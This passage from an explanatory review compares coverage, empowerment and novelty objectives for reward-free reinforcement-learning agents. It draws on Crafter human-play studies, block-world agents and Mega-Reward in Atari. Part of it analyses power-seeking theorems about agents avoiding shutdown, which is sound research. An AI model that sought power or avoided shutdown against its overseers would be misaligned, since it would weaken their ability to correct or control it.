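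The theorem also assumes that the agent behaves optimally, which an agent can't do if it hasn't discovered its options. Turner and colleagues describe a world with two branches. One leads to two final states that are easy to find. The other leads to three, but two of these each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. The second branch offers more power in principle, but an agent learning by trial and error would have more choice in the first. Similarly, a crafting table gives little practical choice to an agent that has never made anything at one.

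### Why the theorem does not settle what an explorer will do

Turner and colleagues' result is about most of the rewards an agent could have. Coverage is a single objective, and no fixed reward for each state can express it, because the value of visiting a state depends on how much time the agent spends in the others. Relabelling the states doesn't change the entropy, so it doesn't produce a set of different objectives, most of which could favour keeping options open.

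If the right side of a fork contains a copy of the left, as the symmetry condition requires, the highest entropy an agent can reach on the right is at least as high as on the left. An agent that had to pick one side permanently would therefore have no reason to prefer the left. But an agent that maximises coverage over many runs can use both sides. In the three-state example, it gets the highest long-run entropy by ending up in each state equally often, so it enters the terminal state in a third of its runs.

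A novelty bonus is closer to what the theorem covers, because at any given moment it assigns a reward to each state. But we know which states it favours, so the theorem's result about most reward assignments tells us little about this one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes this objection in general terms. An agent that values the shutdown state most will shut down, even if most ways of reassigning its values among states would make it avoid shutdown. By the same reasoning, an agent with a novelty bonus should avoid a "game over" screen it has seen thousands of times, but it might seek out death if every death produced a new picture.

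Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how we count states. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad suggests that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, but then we can't conclude from counting states alone that agents will avoid shutdown either.

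An agent that maximises coverage would enter Dreamland if its state description distinguished the sheep. With two states in the room and 98 in Dreamland, it would end up in Dreamland in 98% of its runs. The television in Burda and colleagues' maze is a milder version of the same trap, because the agent could walk away from it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the general argument still contains some truth but may not help much with prediction, because we can't always tell which option offers more power without knowing the agent's goals. We do know the objective of a reward-free agent, so we can work out what it favours.

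### Having options and using them

Empowerment turns the idea of keeping options open into an objective. For a horizon of $n$ steps, it is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n\,;\,S_n\mid s)$$

The mutual information $I$ is the uncertainty about the state after $n$ steps, minus the uncertainty that remains once we know which actions the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent could be in after $n$ steps. An agent that can step onto any of four squares has a one-step empowerment of $\log 4\approx1.39$, and one that is stuck has $\log 1=0$.

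Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, stress that empowerment measures what an agent could do, not what it does. An agent that maximises empowerment looks for a state with many possible futures, and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* describes the same behaviour in worlds without randomness. Once in such a state, the agent has no reason to bring about any future that would leave it with fewer options.

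Empowerment depends heavily on the choice of horizon. If an agent can undo everything it does, over a long enough horizon it can reach every state from every other, so all states have the same empowerment. Such an agent has no reason to carry a tool it could always go back for. With a short horizon, it may need to have the tool in hand. Turner and colleagues criticise this dependence on an arbitrary horizon and point out that empowerment counts only where the agent ends up, ignoring any freedom to choose what happens on the way.

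An extreme case illustrates the difference between coverage and empowerment. Suppose each episode lasts 10 steps and starts with the agent at a hub with 100 exits. Each exit leads to a dead end, where the agent has to stay until the episode ends.

To maximise coverage, the agent should leave at once and choose a different exit in different episodes. It then spends 10% of its steps at the hub and 0.9% in each dead end, which gives an entropy of

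$$-0.1\log 0.1-0.9\log 0.009\approx4.47$$

The maximum entropy for 101 states is 4.62, so this is nearly perfect coverage, but the agent has no choices left for 90% of its time. An agent that maximises one-step empowerment instead stays at the hub for the whole episode, because it has 101 possible next states there, counting the hub itself, and only one in a dead end. Its entropy is therefore zero.

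Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose an objective that falls in between. Their agent tries to follow as wide a variety of future paths as possible, and looks for resources so that it can keep moving. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* writes the value of a state under this objective as

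$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\alpha H(A\mid s_t)+\beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The first term rewards varied actions and the second rewards varied outcomes, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as their weights. The second term is zero at the hub, since the outcome of each exit is fixed. If we also ignore discounting and give the agent only one action in a dead end, its best policy makes every possible path equally likely. There are 901 paths, because the agent can leave at any of nine moments through any of 100 exits, or never leave. On average it spends about half its time at the hub.

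| Objective | Time at the hub | Entropy of visited states |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10% | 4.47 |
| Variety of future paths | 50% | 3.00 |
| One-step empowerment | 100% | 0 |

The theorem about most rewards doesn't support staying at the hub either. The hub offers far more power than any dead end, but if we shuffle the rewards among the 101 states, the highest reward has only a 1 in 101 chance of being at the hub. A patient agent with an ordinary goal would therefore almost always leave. Having many options is valuable to the agent because it can choose the best one, but it gives up the others when it does.

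In a crafting game, an agent can turn a stock of wood into any one of several things. Coverage encourages the agent to make something different in each life, while empowerment may encourage it to keep the wood and leave those options open.

### People and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* tested whether entropy or empowerment correlates with progress in Crafter. It analysed data from 26 children aged eight or older and 24 adults. Each person played for up to 20 minutes without being told a goal or shown a score. Their version of Crafter had longer days than the original and lacked five of the most advanced actions because they didn't fit on the controller.

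The researchers compared these players with agents trained on NovelD's bonus for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar states, on APT's entropy reward, or on a task reward for achievements and health. Another agent acted at random but did nothing on 47.5% of its steps, to match how often people acted. All the trained agents received labels for what was on the screen instead of the image. The researchers took 25 episodes from across each agent's training to compare with the human games.

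They calculated entropy, information gain and empowerment for every player. Information gain was higher when a player took actions they had rarely tried in a given state. For empowerment, they used each player's own experience to estimate how much control each action gave over the next state, then summed the estimates over all states.

Adults scored higher than children and all the agents on entropy and empowerment. On information gain, adults scored higher than the agents but about the same as children. People with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain was not linked to achievements. The researchers suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing.

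Entropy rose quickly in every group and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising at a steady rate. The researchers propose that seeking new states may be most useful early on, and seeking control later. If so, players would become more interested in options as they ran out of new states to find, and they might make more tools late in exploration.

However, this pattern partly follows from how the researchers calculated the two measures. Suppose a player has visited 100 states equally often, with an empowerment of 0.7 in each. The entropy is 4.6 and the total empowerment is 70. If the player visits 200 such states equally often, the entropy rises only to 5.3 but the total empowerment doubles to 140, even though the player has no more control in any one state than before. The total also doesn't show whether players spent their time in states that offered many options.

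The method may even overestimate players' control. The researchers assumed that an action the player had never tried was equally likely to lead to any possible state. If a player tried one action in a state and always got the same result, that result would be easy to tell apart from the random outcomes assumed for untried actions. The state's estimated empowerment would then be nearly $\log 2\approx0.69$, even if the action did nothing.

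The correlations with achievements are also hard to read as evidence about what people were trying to do. Because the state description includes the inventory, collecting items tends to raise total empowerment as well as entropy. People who played longer also had more time to raise both measures and to unlock achievements. Playing time can't explain everything, though, since the researchers also measured average achievements per episode.

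The agent that learned from achievements matched NovelD on both entropy and empowerment, although it received no reward for either. High scores on these measures therefore don't establish a player's motive. Among the trained agents, APT scored lowest on entropy, information gain and empowerment.

Many players also came to the game with ideas about what to collect, since about 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, which has similar materials and tools. The researchers recorded what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who more often named a goal, such as mining or getting meat, unlocked more achievements per episode (a correlation of 0.8). This small, exploratory result suggests that some children were pursuing particular items rather than variety or control in general.

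*What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, a 2023 workshop abstract and earlier account of the research, gave a different result for information gain. It reported that human exploration correlated with all three measures, but that the reward-free agents did not consistently show these correlations. The links with entropy and empowerment appear in both accounts, which makes them more credible, but the change for information gain suggests that such results depend on details of the data or analysis.

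### Control-seeking agents in a block world

Salge and colleagues built agents that explicitly seek empowerment and put them in a small world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. An agent can move, pick up an adjacent block, put it down or destroy it, and it can carry only one block at a time. It doesn't learn. Before each action, it uses an exact model of the world to simulate 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from each possible next state. It counts how many different positions it could end up in, and takes the action with the highest count.

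What the agent is carrying does not affect this count, so it picks up a block either because of the places it could then reach or because the block was in its way. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of useful acquisition than most Crafter experiments, where an item changes the image even if it has no use.

In one test, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of its world. The agent usually took a block from the ground, placed it over the middle of the stream and walked across. It only chose the best next state at each step, but picking up the block and placing it each increased the number of positions it could reach, so it built a bridge without being given that goal.

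Another test shows that this behaviour depends on the agent's body. Salge and colleagues started three control-seeking agents in identical worlds with a flat floor of earth. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the blocks to build staircases. An agent that could fly dug blocks out and destroyed them because they only took up space. An agent that could not climb usually stayed where it was, since it could never get out of a hole, but having the option to dig still raised its empowerment.

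Salge and colleagues also ran about 50 trials in which lava gradually spread across the ground, and no agent died. A dead agent can't move, so it has only one possible position and an empowerment of zero. Most agents survived by standing on a block above the lava, sometimes on an island one block wide. Others dug a shelter and sealed the entrance, or stopped the lava with a dam or a trench. The shelters left agents with more places to go than the islands did, but agents chose islands more often. An agent that looks only for the best next state can evidently end up safe but with few options.

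These results support the claim that seeking options can lead agents to acquire useful resources and protect themselves. But the agents knew the rules perfectly and lived in tiny worlds, the first only 3 by 3 by 8 blocks. They had room for only one block, so they couldn't stockpile. Reward-free agents in Crafter have to discover what a pickaxe does before they can value the options it gives them.

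### Mega-Reward in Atari

In *Mega-Reward*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to reward agents for control in games learned from images. They divide the screen into a grid of 4 by 4 cells. One network estimates which cells the agent's last action affected, and another estimates which cells influence each other from one moment to the next. In Breakout, the agent controls the paddle directly, and once the paddle hits the ball, the method counts the ball as partly under the agent's control too.

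Let $g_t^{h,w}$ be the agent's estimated control over the cell in row $h$ and column $w$, with less weight for actions further in the past. The reward is the increase in total control:

$$r_t=\sum_{h,w}\big(g_t^{h,w}-g_{t-1}^{h,w}\big)$$

Over a whole game, these rewards add up to the agent's control at the end minus its control at the start. An agent that loses control it had gained therefore loses the reward for gaining it, whereas a novelty bonus is never deducted.

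Song and colleagues trained agents on 18 Atari games for 80 million steps and hid the displayed score. Mega-Reward scored higher than RND in 14 games and had the best score in 13 among the reward-free methods they tested. An agent rewarded for empowerment also beat RND in 12 games. Mega-Reward clearly beat a professional human player in seven games and came close in two. Song and colleagues describe this as human-level play, although it did worse than the human in the other nine games.

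The experiment shows that seeking control can teach an agent useful skills from images, but it provides little evidence about gathering, because in most of the 18 games the player shoots, dodges or hits a ball. Results were less encouraging in Craftax-Classic, where Keller and colleagues found that many rewards for control did no better than random actions.

The control an agent measures also depends on how it represents the world. Song and colleagues report that Mega-Reward fails in games that end with a few seconds of flashing screen. The agent learns to kill itself because the flashing registers as control over the whole screen. In the block world, by contrast, death left the agent with nothing it could change. Mega-Reward also fails when the player can move the camera, since every cell then appears to be under the agent's control. It would probably have this problem in Minecraft, where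 turning the camera also gave random agents nearly endless new views.

Estimating what an agent can control can still help it ignore useless novelty. When Song and colleagues added random noise to the image in Montezuma's Revenge, RND averaged 313 points, but it averaged 7,934 when they used their control estimates to hide the parts the agent couldn't influence. The agent was also rewarded with the game's own score, so the result doesn't show what it would have collected without task reward.

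### What each objective leads an agent to acquire

The table compares what an ideal agent would do under each objective. Real agents may behave differently, because they have to discover their options and can only estimate coverage or empowerment.

| Situation | Coverage | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Tool the agent must carry to enter a large area | Fetches it and spends most of its time there | Fetches it if it adds reachable states within the horizon |
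| Useless item | Holds it part of the time if the inventory counts | Keeps it within reach if the inventory counts |
| Key that opening a door uses up | Opens the door soon after getting the key | May keep the key and leave the door shut |
| Wood that can become one of several tools | Makes different tools in different lives | May keep the wood |
| Death | Accepts it if the next life offers enough rarely visited states | Avoids it if a dead agent can't change what it observes |

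Coverage and empowerment both favor fetching the tool, so an agent that fetches one could be following either objective. They differ most on whether to use the key. In the earlier example, an agent holding the key can reach 110 states, 10 with the door shut and 100 with it open. Opening the door uses up the key and leaves only the 100. With a long horizon, empowerment therefore falls from $\log 110$ to $\log 100$ when the agent opens the door, even though coverage requires the agent to go through it. If the state description included only the agent's position, this reason to leave the door shut would disappear.

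Stockpiling thus follows more naturally from empowerment than from coverage. RND seeks unfamiliar views, so its failure to save keys in Montezuma's Revenge is expected, and we can't infer from it whether a control-seeking agent would save them. Song and colleagues compared control-seeking agents across 18 games but left out Montezuma's Revenge, the game in which saving keys matters most.
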